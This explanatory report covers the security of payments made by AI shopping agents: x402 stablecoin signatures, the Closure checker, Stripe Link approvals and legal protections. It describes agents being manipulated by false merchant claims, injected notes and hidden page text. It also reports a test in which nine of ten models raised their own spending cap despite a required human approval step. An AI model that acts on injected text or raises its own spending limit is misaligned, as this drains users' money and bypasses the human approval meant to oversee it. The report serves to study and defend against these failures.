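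With a $150 budget, she would have paid $140 for the premium pair without being asked, but the software could reject that pair if her budget were $100. A tight budget protects her better, but she can set one only if she knows roughly what suitable shoes cost. An agent that researches prices for her could be misled by the shop's false claims before she signs anything.

The shop could also avoid the question by removing the basic pair from the listing it shows to agents. The premium pair would then be the cheapest match, and $140 would look like the normal price. Comparing several shops would help, as long as the comparison software doesn't rely on one shop's description of its rivals.

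### Google's response

Louck and colleagues reported the lookup attack to Google before publishing. They say Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but the fix depended on another unresolved issue. When they wrote their paper, the usual 90-day disclosure period had ended and the attack still worked on the current sample system.

They reported the false product claims separately, and Google was still reviewing that report. The false claims will be harder to fix than the lookup, which needs only an ordinary access check. Google could fill in the constraints in its sample agent and require the trusted surface to show cheaper matches, but neither change would verify a merchant's product claims.

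## Signed wallet permissions that allow more than the user approved

An accurate mandate may still fail to protect a user who pays in stablecoins, because the blockchain doesn't check the mandate. A card issuer can compare each charge with the card's limits before releasing money. On a blockchain, the token contract (the program that records who owns how much of a token) makes the last check and compares a payment only with the fields the wallet signed. You et al. show that a wallet can sign a message that matches every detail of the user's mandate but still lets someone else move her money to any address, long after the purchase.

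### How an x402 payment works

Circle describes x402 as a negotiation protocol, since it lets a seller state terms and a buyer answer them but leaves the payment itself to other systems. According to Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, a purchase usually goes like this:

1. The agent makes a request, and the seller's server answers with its terms, which include the network, token, amount and address to pay.
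2. The agent turns the terms into a payment message, the wallet signs it, and the agent repeats the request with the signed message attached.
3. The server sends the message and its own terms to a facilitator, a service that verifies payments for sellers, and the facilitator checks that they match.
4. The server prepares the order, and the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain.
5. When the blockchain confirms the payment, the server delivers.

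The wallet usually signs a transfer authorization, which Kim, Britz and Knott proposed in *ERC-3009* (2020) and which USDC supports. The authorization specifies the payer, the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest times it is valid, and a nonce that works only once. An example in the x402 specification, *Scheme*, authorizes a payment of one cent (10,000 of USDC's smallest units) within a 65-second window. The facilitator pays the network fee but can't change the amount or the recipient, because that would invalidate the signature.

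Most of these payments are tiny. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, sampled 26,653 USDC authorizations that the Base blockchain processed between May and November 2026. Among the decodable ones, the median was about half a cent, and 99% were below a dollar. A manipulated agent can still ask for a larger payment. Facilitators add other risks. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions, and every one broke at least one of eight security rules. Most of the resulting harm falls on sellers and the facilitators themselves, for example when a buyer gets goods without paying.

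### A coffee order and two possible signatures

You et al. begin with a user who tells her agent to buy coffee from a shop called Bean & Byte by Friday, for at most $25 in USDC on Base.

Suppose the agent asks the wallet to sign a permit instead of a transfer authorization. A permit creates an allowance, a standing right for another party, the spender, to take up to a set amount of a token from the owner's wallet. (The owner can create the same allowance directly with a transaction called an approval.) This permit names the shop's address as the spender, 25 USDC as the amount and Friday as the deadline. Every field matches her instructions. The theft then takes three steps:

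1. Before Friday, someone submits the permit, and the USDC contract records an allowance of 25 USDC for the shop's address.
2. Friday passes, but the allowance remains, because the deadline applied only to submitting the permit.
3. A month later, a thief who has stolen the shop's key uses the allowance and enters his own address as the recipient.

The shop's owner could do the same without any theft. A transfer authorization for the same order would have prevented both of them from doing this.

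| | Permit | Transfer authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Address in the message | The spender, who may take the money | The recipient |
| Where the money can go | Any address the spender chooses | Only to the shop |
| Most that can move | 25 USDC, in one or several payments | 25 USDC, in one payment |
| What Friday's deadline limits | Submission of the permit | The payment itself |

The standard x402 payment paths listed by You et al. never request a permit that names the shop as spender. Such a request would have to come from a manipulated or badly written agent, or from a shop with its own checkout. You et al. did not measure how often such requests occur.

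### Authority closure and refinement

To state the problem exactly, You and colleagues compare two sets of possible payments. One comes from the mandate, which they write as

$$\mathcal{M} = (c,\ a,\ Y,\ \kappa,\ [t_0, t_1])$$

where *c* is the blockchain, *a* the token, *Y* the set of approved payees, *κ* the cap on the total and *[t₀, t₁]* the permitted period. The mandate allows a series of payments if each one uses the right token on the right chain, goes to an approved payee and happens within the period, and if they add up to no more than the cap. They write the set of all such series as $[\![\mathcal{M}]\!]$.

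The other set depends on what the wallet signed. For a single signed object *σ*, the permitted set is called the authority closure, written $\mathrm{Auth}_W(\sigma)$. It contains every series of payments out of the user's account that someone holding *σ* could cause, given the permissions *W* that already exist on the account. The definition assumes that the agent, the shop and the facilitator may all be hostile and may submit *σ* whenever and as often as the contracts allow.

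A signed object refines the mandate if its authority closure contains nothing that the mandate forbids:

$$\sigma \sqsubseteq \mathcal{M} \iff \mathrm{Auth}_W(\sigma) \subseteq [\![\mathcal{M}]\!]$$

A signed permission fails if it allows even one series of payments that the user's mandate forbids. The coffee permit fails because it allows a payment of 25 USDC to a thief next month. A transfer authorization that names the shop, 25 USDC and a window ending by Friday passes because it has only two possible outcomes, one payment to the shop or none, and the mandate allows both.

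### Recipient, total and time

You et al. prove that, for the 13 types of object they study, an object that can move money refines a mandate only if it fixes who receives the money, caps the total and confines payments to the mandate's period. They drop each condition in turn and show that this allows a forbidden payment. Whoever uses the object can pay an address outside *Y* if the recipient isn't fixed, take more than *κ* if the total isn't capped and the account holds more than *κ*, or act before *t₀* or after *t₁* if the time isn't restricted.

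The three conditions are necessary, but the token and the blockchain also have to match. An authorization for 25 wrapped ether would meet all three conditions and cost the coffee buyer far more than $25.

A permit cannot be safe under this definition, whatever its values, because it has no field for the final recipient or for when the allowance ends. The table shows what several common signed objects leave unspecified.

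| What the wallet signs | Who can receive the money | Most that can move | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or permit | Anyone the spender chooses | The approved amount | Until the owner revokes it |
| Permit2 allowance | Anyone the spender chooses | The approved amount | Until the allowance expires |
| Permit2 signature transfer | Anyone the spender chooses | The signed amount, once | Until the deadline |
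| x402 transfer through Permit2 | The signed recipient | The signed amount, once | Between the signed times |
| ERC-3009 transfer authorization | The signed recipient | The signed amount, once | Between the signed times |
| Ordinary transfer, signed but not yet sent | The signed recipient | The signed amount, once | Until its nonce is used |

Permit2 is a contract from the exchange developer Uniswap for tokens without transfer authorizations. The user approves Permit2 once, often for an unlimited amount, and then signs a message for each payment. In the plain version, the message names a spender, who can send the money to any recipient. In the x402 version, the spender is another contract, which forwards the money only to the address in an extra signed field. This protection depends on that contract's code, because a look-alike contract could accept the same message, ignore the extra field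 and pay anyone.

Closure, a checker built by You and colleagues, accepts the initial approval of Permit2 because Permit2 moves nothing without a further signature. But they note in their companion paper that phishing attacks exploit this approval. Once a user has granted it, one careless Permit2 signature can be enough to lose money.

Some users might trust the shop and not mind where it sends its own money. You et al. also tested a relaxed definition that counts any payment the approved payee directs as a payment to that payee. Under this definition, some Permit2 messages are acceptable, but ordinary permits still are not, because their allowances never expire.

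### Delegations and limits that add up

A user who wants coffee every month needs a permission that works more than once. ERC-7710 provides this for smart accounts, which are wallets that run as programs on the blockchain. The user signs a delegation that lets another party make calls from her account, and she attaches restrictions called caveats. A separate contract enforces each caveat and can cancel any call that breaks it. Apps use the ERC-7715 standard to ask a wallet for such a permission.

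A delegation without caveats lets the delegate do anything the account can do, and each caveat removes some of that power. For a purchase, You and colleagues require a cap on the amount, a fixed recipient, a time limit and a restriction to ordinary transfers. The last is easy to overlook, because a token's approval function takes an address and an amount, just as its transfer function does. If a caveat only requires the address to be Bean & Byte's, a delegate can call the approval function with that address, which gives the shop an allowance it can spend anywhere.

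Periodic caps need care too. If a delegation permits an amount *p* in each period and its time window touches *n* periods, the total is

$$A = p \cdot n$$

A cap of 25 USDC a day over a seven-day mandate allows 175 USDC in total. If the mandate starts partway through a daily period, it overlaps eight periods and allows 200 USDC. Without an end date, the total is unlimited, and the delegate could take 9,125 USDC in a year. A wallet that displays "25 USDC per day" is accurate, but a user who wanted to buy one bag of coffee may not realize how much the permission allows in total.

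MetaMask's *Create an x402 server with ERC-7710* shows sellers how to list their facilitators' addresses so that buyers can restrict a delegation to those addresses. This limits who can use the delegation but not who receives the money, so a compromised facilitator on the list could still send the money elsewhere unless another caveat prevents it.

### Three checks that miss the problem

Many wallets show the fields of a message so that the user, or a program, can compare them with the purchase. The coffee permit passes this comparison, as does a permit for 285.09 USDC from the researchers' tests. The test permit's deadline was 30.8 hours after signing, within the 46.4-hour mandate. The test program submitted the permit at once, then used the allowance 31.9 days after signing to send the full amount to the attacker's address. A field comparison can't detect this problem, because the fields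 are correct and the contract allows the money to be spent after the deadline.

An x402 facilitator compares the signed payment with the seller's terms, not with the user's mandate. If a dishonest seller puts a look-alike address in the terms and the agent copies it, the two match and the payment passes. Errors in units pass the same way. AP2's sample mandates state prices in cents, so the $25 coffee is listed as 2,500, and software that reads that as dollars would produce a payment of 2,500 USDC. The facilitator is still working as intended, because its job is to make sure the seller gets paid.

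Simulation runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain before the wallet signs, and shows the result. Simulating the coffee permit shows no change in any balance, because a permit only creates an allowance. If a delegation can be used repeatedly, simulation tests only the first payment, which may be correct. The x402 specification makes simulation the facilitator's only check on ERC-7710 delegations. This check shows that the seller can collect the current payment, but not what else the delegation permits.

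### How Closure decides

Closure runs in the wallet, just before the key signs. From the signed fields and the rules of the contract that will use them, it calculates the token *a* and chain *c*, the possible recipients *R*, the largest total *A* and the period *[f, l]* in which money can move. It accepts the object only if the token and chain match the mandate and

$$R \subseteq Y, \qquad A \le \kappa, \qquad [f, l] \subseteq [t_0, t_1]$$

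For the coffee permit, *R* includes every address and *l* is infinite, so Closure refuses to sign and gives the recipient and the time as the reasons. It assumes the worst case for any contract that isn't in its register of trusted code, and it doesn't count unrecognized caveats as limits. An outdated register therefore blocks some good payments but doesn't let bad ones through.

In the x402 checkouts described earlier, the mandate allowed 25 USDC and the payment software had its own limit of 40 USDC. When the approved shop asked for 26 USDC, the request was within the software's limit, but Closure refused it.

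### The test on 2,130 signed objects

To compare Closure with existing checks, You and colleagues generated 2,130 objects. Some were correct, and the others contained errors such as a wrong address, a late deadline or an open recipient. They ran 62,979 attack programs against these objects on local copies of the contracts, with a substitute for the real token. A program could submit an object, wait, spend an allowance or try a second payment. An object counted as a violation if any program moved money in a way the mandate forbade. The attacks found violations in 1,680 objects and failed against the other 450.

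| Check | Violating objects accepted |
|---|---:|
| Displayed fields match the mandate | 570 of 1,680 |
| Displayed fields and expiry match | 295 of 1,680 |
| Allowlist of addresses, with an amount check | 646 of 1,680 |
| Simulation of the intended payment | 840 of 1,680 |
| Simulation plus a search for leftover allowances | 630 of 1,680 |
| x402 verification, honest terms | 120 of 780 |
| x402 verification, terms written by the seller | 690 of 780 |
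| Closure | 0 of 1,680 |

The x402 rows cover fewer objects because the x402 check applies only to some types. Even with honest terms, the check accepted 120 violations because it compares the deadline with the current time instead of the end of the mandate.

You and colleagues emphasize the 265 violating objects that passed both the field-and-expiry check and the allowlist. These differ a lot in how much harm they could do:

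- 90 are permits and similar objects that let the spender send the money to any address.
- 30 are pairs of authorizations for the same purchase, as an agent might produce when it retries a payment, and together they let the seller collect twice.
- 90 pay the right recipient but can do so before the mandate starts.
- 55 exceed the cap by a few of the token's smallest units, which for USDC are millionths of a dollar.

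So 120 of the 265 could seriously harm a user. These counts don't measure how common such objects are in practice, because the researchers generated 30 for each combination of error and object type.

The losses depended more on the type of permission signed than on the amount entered. In one set of runs, the test account held 2,000 USDC, and each unlimited allowance led to a $2,000 loss. An exact transfer for a trillion times the correct amount failed for lack of funds, but an allowance with the same error exposed the whole balance.

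Closure accepted all 450 harmless objects, while the allowlist rejected 108 of them. Closure accepted 300 violations without its time check, 360 without its recipient check, and 434 without its amount check. Each check therefore catches violations that the other two miss.

### How much the perfect score proves

The same people wrote Closure, the objects and the attacks. If they misunderstood a contract or overlooked a way to use it, the checker and the attacks could contain the same mistake, and their results could match because of it.

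In reply, the researchers added two tests. In one, they gave 71 of the objects to a fuzzer, a program that automatically tries long series of operations. It found violations in 49 of the 56 bad objects and in none of the 15 good ones. The violations it missed in the other seven required precise timing, amounts or order of steps, such as acting within a single second. The fuzzer is only partly independent, because it used the researchers' own code for submitting objects and spending allowances.

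They also made 22 versions of Closure, each with one weakened rule, and checked whether the test objects revealed the change. In 15 versions, at least one decision to accept or reject became wrong. Another six could be detected from the reasons they reported or under the relaxed definition, and the last change made no practical difference. This shows that the test objects would expose an error in one of Closure's existing rules, but the experiment can't show whether Closure is missing a rule.

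During development, the checker and the attack programs sometimes disagreed, and each time the researchers traced the fault to the test software. The checker may have been right each time, but attacks written by another team would be better evidence. Closure has stronger support from a proof that, for the types of object it covers, its calculation never underestimates what an object permits. The proof assumes that the contracts behave as described, which the tests largely confirm.

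### What a transfer authorization leaves open

A transfer authorization that passes Closure still doesn't state which order it pays for or who may submit it. The companion paper by You and colleagues found that 98.7% of the sampled authorizations on Base used a form that anyone holding a copy can submit. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) points out that the ERC-3009 standard recommends a form that only the recipient can redeem when someone other than the payer submits the payment.

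Someone with a copy of a signed authorization can't divert the money, because the recipient and the amount are fixed. They can, however, submit the payment before the facilitator does, so that the seller's attempt fails and the paid order appears unpaid. They can also hold the payment back until it expires. In the sample, half of the authorizations had about five minutes or less left before expiry when they settled, but 0.6% had more than 30 days. A buyer could also use one payment for two orders at the same price if the seller checks only the payee and the amount.

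The wallet can tie a payment to one order without a new contract by using a hash of the order's terms as the nonce. The seller recomputes the hash and rejects a payment for any other order. Restricting who can submit the payment is harder. If the seller has an ordinary account and a facilitator submits the payment for him, the money has to pass through a contract that checks the facilitator's identity and forwards the payment. The researchers built such a contract, Mandatelock, which rejected all 10,800 payments in which they had altered the mandate. It costs about $0.00018 more per payment than a transfer that only the recipient can submit.

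But the wallet screen then becomes less useful. In a test with MetaMask, a widely used wallet, the recipient field showed Mandatelock's address, and the seller's name and address appeared nowhere, so a user could not check the payee on the screen. The researchers suggest that wallets rebuild the hash from the mandate and display the seller it refers to.

### What Closure takes for granted

Users and shops use names and dollars, but Closure needs the mandate in the blockchain's terms, so software has to translate "Bean & Byte" into an address and "$25" into 25,000,000 of USDC's smallest units. Closure relies on a register of payees for the address. If an attacker gets his own address into the register under the shop's name, Closure will approve payments to him.

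The contracts also have to behave as expected. USDC's issuer can upgrade its contract, so a rule that is correct today could become wrong.

As in AP2, repeated use of one mandate is a gap here. The definition of authority closure covers what someone can do with one signed object and no other signature from the user, so several 25 USDC authorizations could each fit the coffee mandate. Closure adds up two authorizations if the wallet submits them as a pair, but if requests arrive one after another, the wallet would have to subtract each signed amount from the remaining cap.

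You et al. want wallets to show what a signature allows instead of listing its fields. Their wording for the coffee permit is "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever", which a user can understand without knowing what a permit is. They also propose that the buyer's software send the facilitator a commitment to the mandate, so the facilitator can check the payment against the buyer's limits as well as the seller's terms.

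Neither change helps a user who approves the wrong purchase. If the seller of the worthless $3 licence gets the importer's agent to propose a mandate to pay him, and the importer approves it, his address becomes the approved payee. Closure would then accept a transfer authorization for $3 to that address. It would still refuse a permit, so he would get the $3 but no standing right to take more.

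## Approval of each purchase in card payments

The importer's approval made the licence seller an approved payee, so the importer's protection depends on what she sees before approving and what her approval permits. In 2026 the payment company Stripe launched a wallet for AI agents that asks the user to approve every purchase. The wallet is part of Link, Stripe's service for saving cards and bank accounts. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that Link powered about 200 agents by October, including Meta's assistant Muse.

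### How an agent pays through Link

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes these steps:

1. The agent checks how the seller takes payment and chooses a type of credential.
2. It sends Link a spend request, which states the price, identifies the seller and describes what the agent wants to buy.
3. The user has 30 minutes to approve or refuse the request.
4. If she approves, the agent collects a credential from Link and pays the seller with it.

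The user approves with a passkey, a fingerprint or a face scan. According to Link, a password isn't sufficient, because the approval has to come from a human. The agent never receives the user's real card number.

By default, the credential is a virtual card that works once. The agent types the card number into the seller's ordinary card form. In Stripe's example, the card expires 12 hours after the agent's request. Some sellers' software instead accepts a shared payment token, which Stripe issues for a single seller. Checkout pages that run on Stripe also accept a Link pay token, which lasts up to 30 minutes and fills in the whole payment form.

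Each credential has a maximum amount. If shipping or tax raises the price, the agent can request a higher amount, and the user has to approve again. With either kind of token, the agent passes on an identifier for the seller's account, and Link uses it to look up the seller. With a virtual card, the agent supplies the seller's name and web address.

It is less clear whether the virtual card works only at the seller the user approved. In Stripe's launch post, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill writes that credentials "can be scoped" by amount, currency and merchant. When Stripe announced the Muse integration, it described the card as "scoped to the approved purchase". The developer documentation explains what happens if a charge exceeds the approved amount, but doesn't say that the card fails at a different seller.

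### Budgets without individual approval

At launch, Hill said that spending limits and purchases without further approval were planned. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reported in October that Link listed budgets as a future function. In early December 2026, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* invited users to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest", but the same text was already on the page in April, so the wording doesn't show that budgets had become available.

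In late November, Link still required biometric approval for each purchase, according to its help page, and Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* still described one approval per spend request, so ordinary users probably couldn't set a budget yet. Link applies its own limits per transaction, per day and per thirty days in addition to these approvals.

Two related products may need fewer approvals. BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins* reports that selected US users can deposit money for the shopping agent Instinct to spend, but does not specify whether they still approve each purchase. Stripe also sells a treasury service that lets businesses choose when an agent's payment needs a person's approval, according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*.

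### Dynamic linking

Since 2019, a European Union rule called dynamic linking has tied the approval of an online payment to a specific amount and payee. The rule is part of the technical standards on strong customer authentication under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the EU's main payments law. The payer must see the amount and payee, and her approval generates an authentication code that is valid only for those details. The payment provider must also protect the displayed details from tampering.

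The standards don't prescribe a method. One way is for the user's device to calculate the code from the payment details:

$$c = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{amount},\ \text{payee},\ n)$$

Here *K* is a secret key shared by the device and the bank, *n* is a number that works only once, and MAC (message authentication code) is a function whose output nobody can predict without *K*. The bank recalculates the code for the payment it receives. If the importer approves €90 for a shoe shop and an attacker changes the amount to €900, the bank gets a different code and refuses the payment.

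When the final price of a card purchase isn't known yet, the user can approve an exact amount for the bank to block on her card. The code is then specific to that amount. The standards also exempt some payments from strong authentication, including many below €30, so a $3 licence could often go through without any approval.

Link's help page lists no EU country among those Link serves, so the rule is useful here only as a test of whether an approval is meaningful. An approval passes if the person sees a payee and amount that come from a source the agent can't rewrite, and if the approval covers only that payee and amount. A trusted display, like the screen on a hardware wallet, doesn't help if it shows a payee name that the agent made up.

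### How Link does on this test

| Requirement | Virtual card | Shared payment token or Link pay token |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the real amount | Yes, as a maximum | Yes, as a maximum |
| The person sees the real payee | Uncertain, because the agent supplies the name | Probably, because Link looks up the seller |
| A higher amount needs new approval | Yes | Yes |
| Another payee can't use the approval | Not clearly documented | Yes, for a shared payment token |

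Link controls amounts well, but its weakest point is controlling who the virtual card pays. Suppose the importer approves $35 for a book from a publisher she knows, and a manipulated agent enters the card number on an attacker's checkout page. If Link doesn't restrict the card to the publisher, the attacker gets the $35. Link could compare the merchant in the card network's authorization request with the approved one, but it would have to match a name the agent wrote with a real merchant account.

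The agent can also change the seller's web address when it raises the amount on an approved request. Raising the amount triggers a new approval. Dynamic linking would require a new approval for a new payee, but Stripe doesn't state whether changing only the address triggers one.

Pay tokens are safer because Link identifies the seller. The agent reads the seller's account identifier from a visually hidden part of the checkout page. A malicious page could put another account there, but Link would then look up that account's owner. The lookup doesn't show that the owner is honest. The licence scam's hidden text linked to a Stripe checkout page, so the scammer already had some kind of Stripe account, and Link would identify him by whatever business name he had registered.

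According to Stripe, Muse's users approve the transaction total directly in the chat. If Muse displays that request itself, a manipulated agent may be able to influence the text around the button. A separate screen from Link, with details that Link had looked up, would be harder to manipulate.

Link describes the approval on its help page as "only an approval of the proposed spend amount" and holds users responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed them. The dynamic linking rule doesn't cover the product either, but it does cover the payee.

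An approval step also gives no protection if the agent can complete it itself. In the spending-cap test described earlier (*I-HITL*; Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one run, despite a step that required human approval. Link's biometric requirement is meant to keep an agent from approving its own requests.

### What approval can't fix

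Even when an approval passes the test, the user must still judge the purchase, and much of what she knows about it comes from the agent. Link requires a description of at least 100 characters, which the agent writes. The agent can also supply the items and totals on the approval screen. An agent that a seller has deceived will repeat the seller's false claims to the user. For the $180 of worthless freight data, the payee and amount would be correct, but the agent might repeat a claim from the provider's page that it has the most complete rates for the importer's route.

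A longer description would only add more of the seller's claims. It might help if Stripe showed facts that don't come from the seller, such as how long he has had an account, whether the user has bought from him before, and how many buyers have asked for refunds. A short record wouldn't distinguish a new scammer from a new honest seller.

A plausible but wrong product is harder to spot. In the running-shoe example, the importer sees a real shop, a real product and the correct price of $140. She has no reason to refuse unless she learns about the $90 pair, for example from A-VIP's question.

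People also get used to clicking "approve". In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's requested permissions while installing it. In an experiment closer to payments, AlZomai, AlFayyadh and colleagues (2008) had a simulated online bank send confirmation messages with altered account numbers. Many participants confirmed the transfers anyway, especially when the alteration was small.

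Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests probably deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But a scammer needs only one approval, and someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

The design of the approval prompt can affect how people respond. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that people shown real browser warnings about insecure connections continued past 70% of Chrome's but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers have different users, so design may not explain the whole gap, but the Firefox figure shows that people don't dismiss every warning by reflex.

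Approving every purchase is practical for shoes but not for tiny payments. The median x402 payment in the sample from You and colleagues was about half a cent, so a $25 budget would cover about 5,000 payments. At five seconds per approval, the importer would need almost seven hours to approve them all. She would have to approve a budget instead, and the agent would again decide who gets paid within it.

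### What card networks verify

Visa and Mastercard have built agent credentials that sellers and banks can check. Exame reports that both companies have partnered with Ant International, a payment company, to verify agents' identities before transactions.

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An agent that Visa has approved signs its web requests to a seller. The signature covers the seller's domain and the page, so a copy won't work on another seller's site. It also includes a time limit and a number that works only once. The seller verifies the signature with the agent's public key before payment, and can let the agent in while blocking unknown bots.

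Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens to use in place of card numbers. Each token ties the payment to a particular agent and to the cardholder's permission, so the network and the card's issuer can recognize an agent's purchase when they decide whether to authorize it.

In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a specification developed with Google that resembles AP2's mandates. It works with a chain of signed records:

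- The card's issuer or another credential provider vouches for the user's key.
- The user signs either an exact purchase or limits for the agent.
- If the user set limits and isn't present, the agent signs the purchase it chose.

Sellers and payment companies can check these records before payment, and each receives only the details it needs. The records can also serve as evidence in a later dispute.

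| System | What it proves | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent sent this request to this seller | Before payment |
| Agent Pay | A registered agent is using a token with the cardholder's permission | During authorization |
| Verifiable Intent | The user signed this purchase, or limits that allow it | Before payment and in disputes |

A deceived agent can pass all three because it is a genuine, registered agent and the purchase may fit the limits the user signed. These systems are more useful against an agent that exceeds its limits or a bot that impersonates an agent.

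### Refunds and disputes

A user who pays by card can ask the seller for a refund after a bad purchase and, if he refuses, dispute the charge with her card's issuer. The issuer can reverse the payment through the card network, and the seller can contest the reversal with evidence. If a dishonest seller has disappeared, the loss usually falls on the bank or payment company that processed his sales, which gives it a reason to check sellers carefully. A stablecoin transfer is final, so the user depends on the recipient to send the money back.

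Suppose *L* is the amount the user lost, *d* the share of it that she notices and disputes in time, and *r* the share of the disputed amount that she recovers. Her remaining loss is

$$L_{\text{net}} = L\,(1 - d\,r)$$

For a stablecoin transfer, *r* is close to zero. In the earlier example, a manipulated agent sent a stranger 5,000 USDC in fifty payments over 16 days. Card networks typically allow about 120 days for a dispute. If the agent had made the same payments by card, the importer could have disputed all fifty after reading her monthly statement. Recovering 60% of the money would have cut her loss from $5,000 to $2,000.

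Disputes help much less with the $3 licence, because few people would notice the charge or bother to dispute it. If 1,538 buyers paid $3 each and 5% of them got their money back, the seller would still keep about $4,380 of $4,614.

A dispute also needs grounds, such as goods that never arrived or weren't as described. The worthless licence should qualify. The $140 shoes probably wouldn't, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The importer would have to return them instead. EU consumer law lets buyers return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. Buyers can lose this right for digital content once the download starts, so it may not help with the $180 data file. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases, and returns there depend mostly on the shop's policy.

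Link handles complaints about duplicate or unauthorized charges itself. It sends users to the seller for delivery problems, and to the company behind the agent if the agent chose the wrong product. The company behind the agent never received the purchase money, so it has no payment to refund, though it can choose to compensate the user.

Stripe has since added free cover for eligible purchases by agents, including returns without fees and a return guarantee, according to a Stripe post of 29 September reprinted in Releasebot's *Stripe Release Notes* (2026). Exame reports that the cover was available first in Muse. The return guarantee could help with the expensive shoes, if the purchase qualifies.

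Instinct's deposits are held in USDC, but BTC-ECHO reports that sellers receive a card payment. Paying by card provides a way to get refunds and possibly to dispute charges, which a direct USDC transfer wouldn't.

### Whether the law treats the payment as authorized

The strongest legal protections in the United States and the EU apply to unauthorized payments. A payment by a deceived agent often won't count as unauthorized, because the user gave the agent permission to pay. If she also approved the exact purchase, as in Link, her claim to these protections is even weaker.

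For US credit cards, federal law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A user who connects an agent to her card has probably given it authority. She can still report a billing error if the goods didn't arrive as agreed. She may also be able to withhold payment over defective goods, but generally only for purchases above $50 from sellers in her state or within 100 miles of her home.

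Regulation E, which covers US debit cards and bank transfers, does not count a payment as unauthorized if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave her card or access code, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. If courts treat an agent like such a person, the user would bear the loss from payments it made before she notified the bank. But the rule was written for people, and how it applies to software is unsettled.

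In the EU, PSD2 treats a payment as authorized if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her payment provider. If a payment is unauthorized, the provider must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, and she usually bears at most €50 of the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. This protection probably doesn't cover a payment that a deceived agent makes with the payer's valid consent.

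PSD2 also allows refunds of some authorized payments that start with the seller, such as card payments. If the user didn't approve an exact amount and the charge is higher than she could reasonably have expected, she can ask for a refund within eight weeks. This could help a user who signed a broad mandate and received an inflated charge, but not one who got the wrong product at a normal price. A successor to PSD2, on which EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025, extends refunds to people deceived by someone posing as their bank, but a dishonest seller can deceive a shopping agent without doing that.

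Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks treat an authorized agent's purchases as the user's responsibility. Nametag sells identity verification, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his account is consistent with the rules. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

Better records could even weaken a deceived user's case. Suppose the importer signed a Verifiable Intent limit of $150 for running shoes, and her agent bought the $140 pair because the shop falsely claimed that the $90 pair was out of stock. In a dispute, the shop could present her signature as proof that she allowed the purchase. She would need evidence that the $90 pair was in stock, such as a copy of the shop's listing from that day, which the payment record doesn't contain.

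## Fixed checks between the model and the payment tool

A payment system can check the records of a buyer's order that would be used in a dispute before any money moves. In this design, the model only proposes a payment. Separate code compares the proposal with rules and records that the model can't change. Only this code can reach the signing key, for example because the code and the key sit in the same enclave.

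### Proposing and authorizing

Suppose the importer's agent reads a freight company's invoice and decides to pay it. The agent writes a short structured proposal, which the checking code must verify. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of formally verified rules for agents, intercepts each tool call before it runs and reads the facts it needs from the database of real records. An injected note claiming that the customer has already approved has no effect, because the software looks up the approval itself.

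According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as operating systems, the check has to run outside the model and cover every way the agent can move money. A rule in the model's prompt can't serve as the check, because injected text can override it. If the importer's agent also has a browser logged in to her bank, an attacker can use the browser to avoid the check on the payment tool.

An attacker can change fewer values when the model supplies fewer of them. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes software that stores the card details a user enters and later reads them from storage instead of from the model's output. The importer's agent could likewise send only an invoice number, and the code would look up the account and the amount. A manipulated agent could then choose only among her unpaid invoices.

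A thorough check covers six fields, and each needs a trusted value from a place where the agent can't write.

| Field | Source of the trusted value | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | A supplier register that only the importer can edit | The account is the one on file for this supplier |
| Amount | The purchase order and the record of goods received | The invoice doesn't exceed what she ordered and received |
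| Purpose | The number of an order she approved | The order is still open |
| Source document | The original invoice, saved with its hash on arrival | No earlier payment refers to it |
| Cumulative total | A ledger that the payment code keeps | This payment leaves the total under the cap |
| Expiry | The date on her approval and the code's own clock | The approval is still valid |

The purpose must refer to a record, because the model's stated reason for a payment proves nothing. The amount check also catches accidental errors, such as the unit conversion mistakes that Mao and colleagues list among the ways a correct decision can lead to a wrong payment.

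*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, includes a supplier-payment task with many of these records. The agent may retrieve purchase orders and receiving records and look for unusual amounts, but it can pay only after the user approves the finished batch. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol, requires human approval only for exceptions. In its example, the agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established supplier by itself, but a $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs approval from two authorized people.

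*Agenra* (2026) is a language for writing rules in which a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that allows it. A call that still lacks something the rules require has to wait. This is stricter than AESP, where one permissive policy is enough to allow a call.

### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes a capability gate, which determines which tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which covers whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. An agent that may issue refunds passes the capability gate whichever account it names. Checking the format of the account number doesn't help, because an attacker's number has the same format as the merchant's. Common software for building agents leaves per-call authorization to the developer.

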